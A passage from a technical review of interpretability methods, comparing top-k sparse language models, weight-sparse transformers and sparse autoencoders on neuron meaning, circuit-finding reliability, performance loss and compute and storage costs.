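| 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.69 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 7 | eight groups of 1 | 0 | 0 |

The advantage of mixed neurons shrinks as the layer gets wider and disappears at six neurons, where each neuron can represent one feature and the state with no active neuron covers the last two. With seven neurons, which is N − 1, every feature has its own state, and any neuron that merged two features would raise the loss. In this example, whether single-meaning neurons have an advantage depends on the number of features relative to the number of neurons.

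Two simplifications in the example make mixing look less attractive than it may be in a real layer. The first is that only one neuron can fire at a time. If up to two of the three neurons can fire together, the layer has seven states instead of four, and the loss on eight features falls from 0.69 to 0.17. Each neuron then fires for at least three features.

The example also treats neurons as on or off, while real activations vary in strength. Suppose the eight features are numbered 0 to 7, a neuron's activation x equals the number of the feature present, and the model gives the token for feature t the score 2ctx − ct², with c a large constant. That score is highest when t equals x, so a single neuron's activation could be enough to distinguish all eight features.

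The result also depends on the loss. Suppose training instead minimised the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the right token and 0 for the others. In a group of n features the best prediction is still 1/n for each, and the error is

(1 − 1/n)² + (n − 1)/n² = 1 − 1/n

Weighting each group's loss by n/N and summing gives a total loss of (N − m − 1)/N. This total doesn't depend on the group sizes, so merging features brings no benefit. With eight features and three neurons, the loss is 0.5 however the features are divided.

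Squared error can even favour neurons with one meaning when some features are more common than others. If A is twice as common as each of the other three features, a neuron for A alone has a squared error of 0.40 and a neuron for A and B has 0.47, while their cross-entropy losses are equal. Language models train on cross-entropy but SAEs train on squared error, which is why Bricken and colleagues could reject sparse architectures and still trust SAEs.

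But removing the incentive to mix features doesn't guarantee that each neuron has a single meaning. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks on squared error to recover 512 features from 64 numbers, using a layer of 1,024 neurons. Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of single-meaning neurons. In the best case, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one dedicated neuron, while slower learning rates left many neurons firing for a large share of the features.

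Jermyn and colleagues could steer training towards neurons with single meanings by starting every neuron with a negative offset, so that none fired at first. Adding neurons also helped, in line with the table above. Since the details of training matter as well as the loss, the way a top-k model is trained may affect how close its neurons come to having one meaning each.

Sparse Transformer's AutoInterp score of 0.866 is compatible with the argument from 2023, though the two seem to conflict at first. The four-feature example predicts the cleanest neurons when there are many neurons relative to features, and 8,192 neurons per layer for simple children's stories is a favourable case. The score therefore provides little evidence about general text.

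Korznikov and colleagues scored only one sparse model. They have published the models with other widths, so anyone could check whether narrower layers with the same k = 8 have more mixed neurons. If k alone makes the neurons clean, the score should barely change with width.

A neuron whose description scores 0.866 could also have a second meaning. Half of the test's passages don't activate the neuron. If the description fits none of those, it can score 0.866 by fitting only 73% of the passages that do. The remaining 27% could be a different kind of text that the description leaves out.

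A neuron's second meanings are most likely to appear among its weak activations, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found for ordinary neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B. When the test sampled the whole range of activations instead of only the strongest, the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than those of transcoder latents, and a neuron's activations across that range often formed several coherent groups. A top-k layer removes many weak activations but not all, because a weakly active neuron can still be among the eight strongest on a token where little else responds.

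Korznikov and colleagues print examples for each of their 20 hand-checked neurons, including some at about a tenth of the neuron's peak activation. The neuron for the lesson at the end of a story still fits its description at that strength, firing on "learned that" and "learned their lesson". The neuron for punctuation before a surprise fits its description when it fires strongly, but the description is a poor guide to its weaker activations. Of the four examples at about half its peak, two fall on the word after the punctuation, such as "a" in "something strange - a broken wheel", and the other two are unrelated to such punctuation, such as "day" in "Earlier that day". At a tenth of its peak, it fires on "that" in "she heard that" and on "it" in "Lily didn't like it".

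### The parts that stay dense

The top-k rule makes units selective only in the layers where it applies. In Takahashi and colleagues' 24-layer models, the last two layers lack the rule, and both kinds of entropy rise sharply there. Layer 23 receives a vector with only 64 nonzero entries, but its output is dense and its units are much less selective.

Takahashi and colleagues interpret the rise as the model bringing information back together before it predicts a token. The rise would also appear if the layers returned to normal once they were no longer forced to be sparse, and the entropy curves can't distinguish between these explanations.

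The model keeps two layers dense because this helped it predict text. In an eight-layer test, perplexity on held-out educational text was 19.40 with every layer sparse, 17.06 with one dense layer, 16.13 with two, and 14.67 with all layers dense. On Wikipedia text the order of the sparse models reversed, with 44.93 for the fully sparse model and 71.23 for the one with two dense layers, so leaving layers dense doesn't always help.

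The dense layers also limit how fully an investigator can explain a prediction. Boosting the "science" unit changed the model's story, but the path from the unit to the predicted word ends with two layers of ordinary attention and ordinary neurons. To explain how the unit produces the word, an investigator has to explain these layers too, which is no easier than in any other model.

In Sparse Transformer, every MLP layer is sparse, while the residual stream and attention are dense. A neuron in the fifth and last layer takes its input from the residual stream at its position, which is the sum of everything earlier parts of the model have added there, apart from a rescaling. That sum consists of one initial token vector, at most 32 vectors from neurons in the four earlier MLP layers, and 40 vectors from attention, one for each of eight heads in five layers. An investigator can calculate how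 much each of the 32 neurons contributes by multiplying its activation by the fixed match between its output vector and the later neuron's input pattern, exactly as with transcoder latents.

The 40 attention vectors are harder to explain. Each head takes a weighted mixture of information from earlier positions, and the weights depend on how well a "query" vector at one position matches the "key" vectors at the others. All of these come from the dense stream, and the top-k rule doesn't simplify them. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", attention has to carry the fact that Jack is hungry to the end of the sentence, but the circuit lists only MLP neurons.

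### Finding the circuit

A list of the neurons that fired also doesn't explain a prediction, because someone still has to work out which of them matter for the next word.

Korznikov and colleagues searched for circuits, with results that varied from prompt to prompt. Circuits limited to 20 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the original probability in 14 of 16 cases, but removing those neurons cut the probability to a fifth or less in only 11. For "He wrapped the gift in colorful shiny", no circuit of up to 50 neurons reached 95% of the model's probability for "paper". For "She opened the book and started to", removing a circuit of up to 50 neurons never cut the probability of "read" to a fifth, probably because the model has several ways of reaching that word.

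The number of possible connections adds to the difficulty. Each neuron reads from and writes to all 256 entries of the stream, so almost every neuron has some influence on almost every neuron in later layers. Two layers of 8,192 neurons have about 67 million such pairs between them. The top-k rule limits how many neurons are active on a given token but removes none of these connections.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI removed most of a model's connections by applying a top-k rule to its weights. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix by absolute value and set the rest to zero. They usually started with a dense model and tightened the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to just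 a few entries of the residual stream.

They also limited activations, though much less strictly than weights, by keeping the largest quarter at each point in the MLPs and in attention. More activation sparsity helped at first, but beyond a certain level it worsened the balance between predictive ability and clear circuits. Weight sparsity was the main constraint, and it let them keep many more units active without mixing the units' meanings.

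Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they trained an on/off switch for every node to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. They fixed each switched-off node at its average activation. The connections left between the remaining nodes form the circuit. At the same task loss, circuits in the weight-sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models that predict code equally well.

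The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in a later attention layer uses the first neuron to find where the string began and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The model then predicts the matching mark. The neurons and attention channels involved have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so an investigator could plausibly trace the circuit without knowing the task beforehand.

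A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention channel detects opening brackets, and its head averages this signal over the preceding text, which measures how deeply the list is nested. Another head converts that measure into a yes or no. The average should shrink as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. This is better evidence than a good description, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a mistake on inputs they had not used to find it.

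The bracket circuit also shows the limits of the approach. Its nesting signal has a different strength outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list, so a description of when it fires would miss most of what it does. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit drawing omits other parts that have 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without the task. They chose the circuits they examined by hand because these looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day. They report that some nodes in their circuits are not monosemantic on general code, and that concepts in harder tasks are often spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

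In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights have a clear role, without first choosing a task to study. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions to identify such tokens. To test a function, they restored the weight only at the tokens it picked out. For a good function, this should recover at least 75% of the lost predictive accuracy, and restoring the weight everywhere else should recover at most 25%. They excluded functions that were true of more than half of all tokens, and repeated the test on ten new samples of text.

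By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model had a reliable description. The share was 9.6% in a second weight-sparse model, which Drori trained on simple stories. It was 1.5% in Drori's dense model of the same design and 0.4% in Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model. Weight sparsity clearly helps, but most nonzero weights in both sparse models still lack a reliable description. The true share of describable weights may be higher, because the functions use only nearby tokens and can't express, for example, that a phrase refers to a person. Even a successful function describes when a weight matters but not what it computes.

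One neuron in the OpenAI model fires on numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, each with its own description. Some respond to one-digit numbers and others to two-digit or three-digit ones. The label "fires on numbers" is correct, but it covers several distinct mechanisms.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examines vision transformers that were pruned after training by removing a large share of their weights. In one model, the circuits contained 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights after pruning but spread over more nodes. Removing 70% of the weights by magnitude enlarged that model's circuits by 3.75 percentage points. Pruning a finished model removes connections without reorganising the computation, which suggests that the compact circuits in OpenAI's models come from keeping the weights sparse during training.

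The method for extracting circuits is also open to doubt. In 2026, Drori repeated the OpenAI work on models trained on simple stories and confirmed much of it. Sparse models had smaller circuits than dense ones on two of three tasks, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one.

Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the sensible version, the model had to predict "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence. In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No part of the model had learned to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version needed about ten. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense version needed more nodes, but 30 is still very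 few for a behaviour that the model doesn't have.

Pruning also changed how some nodes worked. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly from the last token to the name. In a pruned circuit for the pronoun task, the same head spread its attention evenly over all tokens, and the circuit worked only because its remaining nodes fired on names and almost nowhere else. In another circuit, a node that was positive for men's names in the full model became negative for women's names. A third node detected questions after pruning, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't show whether the sentence was a question.

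Such circuits can also fail on new inputs where the full model succeeds. In one task, the model had to give the pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence, and every sentence used for pruning had one man and one woman. The full model also did well when both people had the same gender, giving the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Drori ran pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences. They had probably kept a shortcut that picks the opposite gender to the second name, which works on every sentence in the pruning set.

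A search can find a circuit that isn't really there. Suppose five neurons change a word's score by +3, +2, +2, −2 and −3, for a total of +2. A circuit with only the second neuron gives exactly the right score when the other four are off. Removing that neuron while keeping the others brings the score to zero, so it also appears necessary. It passes both tests, although the other four neurons also affect the score and just happen to cancel out. A search over thousands of nodes has many chances to find such cancellations, and rewarding small circuits makes the search more likely to select them.

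Drori limits the conclusion to the pruning method. The results provide little evidence on whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. They also apply less directly to OpenAI's circuits than to Drori's, because Drori set the removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average activation. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

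Gao and colleagues accept that replacing supposedly irrelevant nodes with their average values is an imperfect test. A stricter test replaces each of these nodes with values it takes on other text, and in their early experiments this was much harder for circuits to pass. Removing a different random set of nodes each time would also help, because the search could no longer rely on one particular cancellation.

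The choice of method can change conclusions about a model's circuits even when the model stays the same. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) studies this effect, and trains a model of about 416 million parameters at five levels of weight sparsity, from dense to 90% zeros, to measure how sparsity affects such conclusions.

The same caution applies to circuits in top-k layers. Korznikov and colleagues' search sets every MLP neuron outside the circuit to zero, as Drori did. Each neuron's vector is known exactly, but that doesn't show that the search chose the right neurons. They checked that removing the circuit hurts the prediction, but the circuit in the example with five neurons passes that check too. They also found that removing 11 random neurons changes almost nothing. This shows little if they drew the 11 from all 40,960 MLP neurons, because at most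 400 of those fire on a ten-token prompt and a random draw would usually miss them all. They report no test with a nonsense target, such as a word the model would never choose after "went looking for something to". That test would show how much of the circuit's success comes from the search itself.

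## What each route costs in performance and compute

A top-k layer's output is an exact sum of its active units' contributions, but the model predicts text less well than a dense model of the same size, or needs extra width to match it. Either drawback applies every time the model runs. A sparse autoencoder leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't affect people who use the model, but researchers need compute and storage after training for every layer they study.

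### Worse prediction in TopK LMs

Takahashi and colleagues trained dense and top-k models of equal width and depth on the same 20 billion tokens. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. The difference in loss between two models is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their perplexities:

gap = ln(top-k perplexity ÷ dense perplexity)

With 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries, this is ln(12.32 ÷ 11.22), or 0.09 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The table gives results on held-out text of the kind the models trained on.

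| Stream width | Layers | Dense perplexity | Top-k perplexity | Gap (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 14.67 | 16.13 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12.67 | 15.25 | 0.19 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 11.76 | 14.96 | 0.24 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 11.22 | 12.32 | 0.09 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 9.89 | 11.77 | 0.17 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 9.33 | 11.63 | 0.22 |

The gap more than doubles between 8 and 24 layers because the top-k models gain little from depth. At width 2,048, tripling the number of layers improves the dense model by 0.18 nats and the top-k model by 0.06. At both widths, the 24-layer top-k model is slightly behind the 8-layer dense one. This is probably because each sparse layer can pass on only 64 values, so a deep model can't accumulate much more information in its stream than a shallow one. Large language models have many more than 24 layers, so this trend matters more than any single gap.

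Takahashi and colleagues describe the top-k models' accuracy on standard tests as "largely on par" with the dense models'. For the largest pair they report "differences of just a few points" across all six tests. The next table gives figures to check this against. Its last column adds a narrower dense model with almost the same perplexity as the top-k model. All three models have 24 layers. The first two rows are perplexities, where lower is better, and the other rows are percentages of correct answers.

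| Test | Guessing | Dense, width 2,048 | Top-k, width 2,048 | Dense, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, educational text | – | 9.33 | 11.63 | 11.76 |
| Perplexity, Wikipedia | – | 11.73 | 21.98 | 15.99 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 64.06 | 32.62 | 56.27 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 25 | 29.52 | 21.42 | 24.06 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 25 | 37.49 | 27.90 | 32.11 |
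| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 25.40 | 27.80 | 21.80 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 53.20 | 52.33 | 48.93 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | near 0 | 38.81 | 35.11 | 31.61 |

The claimed parity holds on OpenBookQA and Winogrande, but the dense model is barely better than guessing on both, so the top-k model has little accuracy to lose. On ARC-Easy, the top-k model scores 31 points below the dense model and less than 8 points above guessing. On HellaSwag, it keeps about 3 of the dense model's 12 points above guessing. LAMBADA is the only test on which the dense model does well and the top-k model stays close.

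The comparison with the narrower dense model is more worrying. The top-k model predicts educational text slightly better than this model does, but it scores 24 points lower on ARC-Easy and its loss on Wikipedia is about 0.32 nats higher. Perplexity on the training distribution therefore underestimates how much the top-k rule hurts performance, and the additional harm seems to appear on text unlike the training text. The scores may be noisy because the models are small and the training runs were short, but the gap on ARC-Easy appears at every width and depth in the study.

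### Buying performance back with width

A developer can compensate for sparsity by widening the residual stream. Takahashi and colleagues tested this on 8-layer models, always with 64 active entries and two dense layers at the end.

| Stream width of the top-k model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 16.13 |
| 2,048 | 12.32 |
| 3,072 | 10.91 |
| 4,096 | 10.16 |
| 8,192 | 10.28 |

The dense models reached 14.67 at width 1,024 and 11.22 at width 2,048. By interpolation between the rows, a top-k model would need to be about 1.3 times as wide to match the first result and about 1.4 times as wide to match the second. The number of attention weights grows with the square of the stream's width, and the number of MLP weights grows in proportion to the width if the number of MLP neurons stays fixed. Making the stream 1.4 times as wide therefore nearly doubles the number of attention weights and adds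 about 40% to the number of MLP weights.

Widening stops helping at about 4,096 entries. The best perplexity in the series, 10.16, is still worse than the 9.33 of the 24-layer dense model with half the width. The gap is largest at 24 layers, where a top-k model needs nearly twice the width to match a dense one. At 2,048 entries it reaches 11.63, about level with the dense model's 11.76 at 1,024. Takahashi and colleagues report no wider top-k model with 24 layers, so the width needed to match the dense model with 2,048 entries is unknown. Widening also doesn't close the accuracy gap. The 8-layer top-k model with 4,096 entries predicts educational text better than the 8-layer dense model with 2,048, but it scores 39% on ARC-Easy, compared with the dense model's 58%.

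Allowing more active entries helps even less. In an 8-layer model of width 1,024, perplexity was 18.75 with 8 active entries, 16.13 with 64 and 15.81 with 512, against 14.67 for the dense model. (Some accuracy rows in this experiment are exact copies of one another, so only the perplexities are usable.) Even with 512 entries, half the stream's width, the gap to the dense model is about four-fifths of the gap with 64. Most of the loss in performance at this size therefore doesn't come from the small number of active entries. It may come from applying any such rule to the stream. An ordinary stream carries its values forward unchanged, including negative ones, while the top-k rule filters them after every layer. If so, the same rule may reduce performance less inside the MLP, where an activation function already does some filtering.

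### The exchange rate between width and sparsity

Korznikov and colleagues put the rule there, and their grid of 35 models gives the most systematic measurement of the trade. They fitted one formula to the final loss of all 35:

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is the number of MLP neurons divided by the width of the residual stream, and K is the number of neurons that may fire at each position. Both exponents are negative, so the loss falls as M or K increases. Doubling M lowers the loss by about 2.6%, and halving K raises it by about 1%.

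To make a model sparser without making it worse, M has to rise enough to cancel the change in K. Suppose K falls from 64 to 8, a factor of 8. The factor K^(−0.015) then grows by 8^0.015, and M must grow by w, where

w^0.038 = 8^0.015, so w = 8^(0.015 ÷ 0.038) ≈ 2.3

The layer needs about 2.3 times as many neurons. This factor ranges from 1.9 to 3.0 at the ends of the 95% intervals for the two exponents.

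The formula accounts for 94% of the variation in loss across the grid, but its errors are not much smaller than the effects of sparsity, which are small. For the main model, with M = 32 and K = 8, it predicts a loss of 1.44, and the measured loss was 1.466. That error of about 0.025 nats is more than half of the 0.044-nat increase it predicts for cutting K from 64 to 8. The exchange rate of 2.3 is therefore approximate.

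It also applies only to moving between two sparse models. The dense model that predicts text about as well as the main sparse model has M = 4, so going from no limit to eight active neurons took eight times as many neurons, and so eight times as many MLP weights. Running the sparse MLPs also takes more arithmetic, because a top-k layer has to compute every neuron's input to find the eight strongest. For each token, one dense MLP layer with 1,024 neurons needs about 0.5 million multiplications. The sparse layer needs about 2.1 million to compute its 8,192 neurons and almost none to write its output, since only eight neurons contribute. That is about four times as many multiplications as the dense layer, even with software that skips every zero.

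Korznikov and colleagues expect the extra compute to be manageable in large models, because mixture-of-experts designs already widen their MLPs by 8 to 64 times without a matching increase in compute. But those designs save compute by choosing a few experts before calculating any neurons, which a plain top-k layer can't do. To save compute the same way, a sparse model would have to combine the two kinds of selection. MoE-X did this, with slightly worse perplexity than an ordinary mixture of experts.

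Dead neurons limit how far widening a model can make up for the performance lost to sparsity. When the main model's width doubles, the share of dead neurons jumps to 22.9%, so the number of working neurons per layer rises only from about 7,900 to about 12,600. With K = 16, the share at that width is still 15.7%. The dead neurons also use memory and computation. Better resampling, or the extra loss that Gao and colleagues use for dead latents, might recover some of them, but Korznikov and colleagues didn't test either.

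The formula may not carry over to general text. Children's stories are simple, so a few neurons per layer may be enough to represent what matters at each word. A legal contract or a program probably involves more features at once, so a limit of eight would discard more of them. An easy dataset would also tend to produce small exponents, because even the narrowest model already predicts fairly well and extra capacity can improve it only a little.

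The models in the grid also all have five layers and a residual stream of 256 entries, so the grid can't show whether the penalty grows with depth as it does in TopK LM. The formula predicts that loss falls towards zero as the MLP gets wider, but real text has some unpredictability that no model can remove, so the formula should fail somewhere beyond the widths in the grid.

The weight-sparse transformers that OpenAI trained on Python code need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Even an eightfold increase in MLP neurons adds little compute by comparison.

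### What a dictionary costs to train

Sparse autoencoders mainly require compute and disk space for training, and researchers have to train a separate one for each place in the model they want to study.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account. It describes Google DeepMind's first large collection of SAEs, which covers every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and a few layers of the 27-billion one. The main set has more than 400 SAEs, and the total is more than 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. Training them took over 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

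Training one SAE takes little compute compared with training the whole collection. For an SAE with 131,072 latents, one training step on a batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion activations, as most of the SAEs did, takes about 24 hours. The total compute is large because the collection covers three positions in every layer, with two or more dictionary sizes and several levels of sparsity for each size.

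Training SAEs afterwards can also take a lot of storage. Each activation from the 9-billion-parameter model has 3,584 entries of 4 bytes each, so eight billion activations from one position in one layer fill about 100 tebibytes (TiB). Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 petabytes) across the whole project. They estimated that keeping the data for 10 to 100 days costs at least ten times less than regenerating it once. Researchers usually train on the same activations many times because they rarely know the right settings in advance. Training a single SAE on the larger model also requires reading more than a gibibyte per second, so Lieberum and colleagues built shared servers that feed several training runs from one read of the disk.

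A set of SAEs can also be larger than the model. An SAE with 131,072 latents on the 9-billion-parameter model has about 940 million weights. One for the residual stream after each of the 42 layers brings the total to about 39 billion, over four times as many as the model has. Computing the latents while the model runs also takes arithmetic. The encoder for one layer adds about 5% to the model's own arithmetic, but encoders for all 42 layers add about twice as much as the model needs. A developer who monitored every layer of a deployed model would therefore lose much of the advantage of leaving the model unchanged.

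Producing *Gemma Scope 2*, the collection for the Gemma 3 models, meant storing about 110 petabytes and training more than 1 trillion parameters, according to McDougall and colleagues, whose announcement gives no figure for compute. That is about five times the storage of the first collection. The standard set has SAEs at three positions in every layer and transcoders for every MLP, both with and without a skip connection. All of these come in two sizes and two levels of sparsity, which makes 1,240 dictionaries for the 62-layer, 27-billion-parameter model.

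Cross-layer transcoders take more compute to train than single-layer ones, because each latent needs separate output weights for every layer it writes to. A model with 26 layers needs 351 blocks of output weights, compared with 26 for separate transcoders, and the number grows with the square of the depth. McDougall and colleagues reduced the arithmetic with code that computes only active latents, and started training from finished single-layer dictionaries instead of random weights. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They note that full collections of dictionaries still take a lot of compute compared with simpler tools such as probes, classifiers trained on activations to detect one chosen property.

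Each new version of a model needs further sparse autoencoder training, though usually less than the first version did. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started from the sparse autoencoders of the base models and trained them further on conversations, which took less time than starting again. The compute multiplies for researchers who follow a model through its training, because every saved copy needs a sparse autoencoder, whereas a top-k model's units need no further training.

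### Larger dictionaries and smaller budgets

Training compute rises quickly as an SAE gets more latents. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to finish training grows as the number of latents to the power 0.65, so ten times the latents need about 4.5 times the tokens. Unless the software skips inactive latents, each token also takes about ten times the arithmetic, and total compute rises about 45 times.

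The returns are small. Gao and colleagues also measured the lowest normalised error an SAE can reach with a given amount of compute, and fitted this curve:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The chart marks values of C from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth, so training a single SAE is a negligible expense for the company that trained the model. The formula gives an error of 0.31 when C is a ten-millionth and 0.24 when it is a hundred-thousandth. Halving the part of the error above 0.09 would take 2^(1 ÷ 0.084), or nearly 4,000, times the compute. More compute therefore does little to close the gap between the SAE and the model, and GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in remains about as good as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

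A team with modest hardware can train dictionaries for small models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 14 GPUs to train SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They covered every layer of the versions with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, but only the residual stream of the first nine layers of the 8-billion version. They say the training takes a lot of compute and hope that publishing the results will save others from repeating it. This is an advantage of the dictionary route, because once Google or Alibaba has released a collection, anyone can use it to study the same model.

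Training a transcoder may partly reproduce units that the model already had. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that many transcoder latents closely match one of the model's own neurons in both what they read and what they write. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, such latents make up 6% of the dictionary and 58% of all latent activations for the 1-billion-parameter model, and 37% of the dictionary and 83% of activations for the 27-billion-parameter model.

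An alternative with far fewer trained weights is to keep about 50 of the strongest neurons at each position and train only a small correction to their combined output. Without the correction, this version reconstructs the layer worse than guessing its average output. With it, the model's predictions stay closer to the original than they do with transcoders. For Gemma 3 4B, the correction is a matrix of about 6.6 million weights per layer, while a transcoder with 262,144 latents has about 1.3 billion. However, the neurons are harder to interpret, because their weaker activations are more mixed than those of transcoder latents and they rarely pick out specific phrases. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder latent fired most strongly on the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did.

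### The two bills compared

If a top-k model needs more arithmetic per token to match a dense model, every request it serves costs more. A collection of sparse autoencoders has a mostly fixed cost that doesn't depend on how many people use the model. The fixed cost is easily the smaller one for a widely used model, but it can be the larger one for a small research model that few people run.

| Cost | Top-k layers in the model | Dictionary on a finished model |
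|---|---|---|
| Prediction in normal use | 0.09 to 0.24 nats per token worse at equal width in TopK LM, and more on unfamiliar text | Unchanged |
| Extra width to catch up | About 1.3 to 1.4 times the stream width with 8 layers and nearly 2 times with 24 (TopK LM); 8 times the MLP neurons (Sparse Transformer) | None |
| Training | A new model from scratch | About a day on eight TPUv3 chips for one SAE with 131,072 latents; over 20% of GPT-3's compute for the first Gemma collection |
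| Storage | Only the model's own weights | About 100 TiB of activations per position and layer for Gemma 2 9B; 110 petabytes for the Gemma 3 collection |
| Studying saved copies from training | No extra training | A new or updated dictionary for each copy |
| Loss when only the readable units remain | None in the sparse layers, since the units are the layer | GPT-4 falls to the level of a model with 10% of its pretraining compute |
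| Largest model tested | About 1 billion parameters | GPT-4 |
| Who pays, and when | The developer before release, then everyone who runs the model | The researcher after training; others can reuse the result |

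## Whether a redesigned model computes as an ordinary one does

A developer could understand every unit in a top-k model and still learn little about the dense models that people use. The top-k rule changes which solutions training favors, so a model trained under it may represent different features from a dense model, or combine the same features by a different algorithm. An SAE avoids this problem because it describes the dense model itself, though imperfectly.

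Two models can be alike in behaviour, in features or in mechanism. They behave alike if they make the same predictions on the same text. They have the same features if they represent the same properties of the text, even if they use different units to do so. They share a mechanism if they combine those features in the same way to produce the prediction. Suppose two models close nested lists in Python code. One counts the opening brackets, and the other computes the fraction of tokens so far that are opening brackets. Both represent how deeply the list is nested, and both close short lists correctly. But their mechanisms differ, so their predictions differ on long lists, because the fraction shrinks as the list gets longer even though the count does not.

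Two models with the same average loss may not behave the same way, let alone compute the same way. Takahashi and colleagues' TopK LM did much worse on school science questions than a dense model with similar loss.

### Shared difficulties and shared mistakes

Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers on Python code and found that the tokens these models predict badly are largely the ones that dense models predict badly. They call this result preliminary, and it is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because some tokens are hard for any model to predict, such as the name a programmer will give the next variable. A more informative test would be whether a sparse model agrees with a dense one as closely as two dense models agree with each other.

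Mistakes that the sparse and ordinary models share are stronger evidence that they compute in the same way. The sparse model's circuit for closing lists detects nesting from the average of a signal for opening brackets, so it fails on long nested lists. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold for a double closing bracket is 0.08. After 20 tokens, the average is 0.05 for a flat list and 0.10 for a nested one, so the model closes both correctly. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, and the model closes it with a single bracket. Conversely, an unmatched opening bracket in a code comment raises the average for a flat list, and Gao and colleagues used such a comment to make the sparse model add a second closing bracket.

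Gao and colleagues used the sparse circuit to predict, correctly, that dense models of similar ability would also fail on long nested lists. This doesn't show that the dense models average their brackets, because a model that tracks nesting in some other way might also lose track when the opening brackets are far back. Showing a common mechanism would require finding the averaged signal in a dense model and checking that the model's mistakes vary with the signal's strength, as they do in the sparse model.

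The result of directly comparing two models' circuits depends on the method. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* compared a dense transformer with a version that has 75% of its weights set to zero. Both predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Their circuits had few groups of connections in common, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. The ten highest-scoring attention heads in each model seemed to agree much better, but much of that agreement came from ties. If only three heads in each model scored above zero, for example, a fixed rule for breaking ties would fill the other seven places with the same heads in both models, so they would appear to share at least 70% of their top heads. With random tie-breaking, the measured overlap fell sharply.

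Low overlap doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. Two models trained separately can learn the same algorithm but use differently numbered heads for the same job.

### Bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

One way round this is to train the sparse model to correspond to a particular dense model. Gao and colleagues did this with bridges, which translate between the two models' residual streams before each attention step and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder f, which predicts the sparse model's vector from the dense model's, and a decoder g, which translates the other way. The encoder is a matrix followed by a top-k rule that keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, and the decoder is a matrix. A bridge is therefore an SAE whose latents are the entries of another model's residual stream. These latents have to reconstruct an activation, as in an ordinary SAE, and also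 have to be values that the sparse model can compute with.

Write dᵢ and sᵢ for the dense and sparse vectors before sublayer i, and y for the dense model's prediction. Training adds three terms to the sparse model's usual language-modelling loss:

L_match = Σᵢ [error(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + error(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)]

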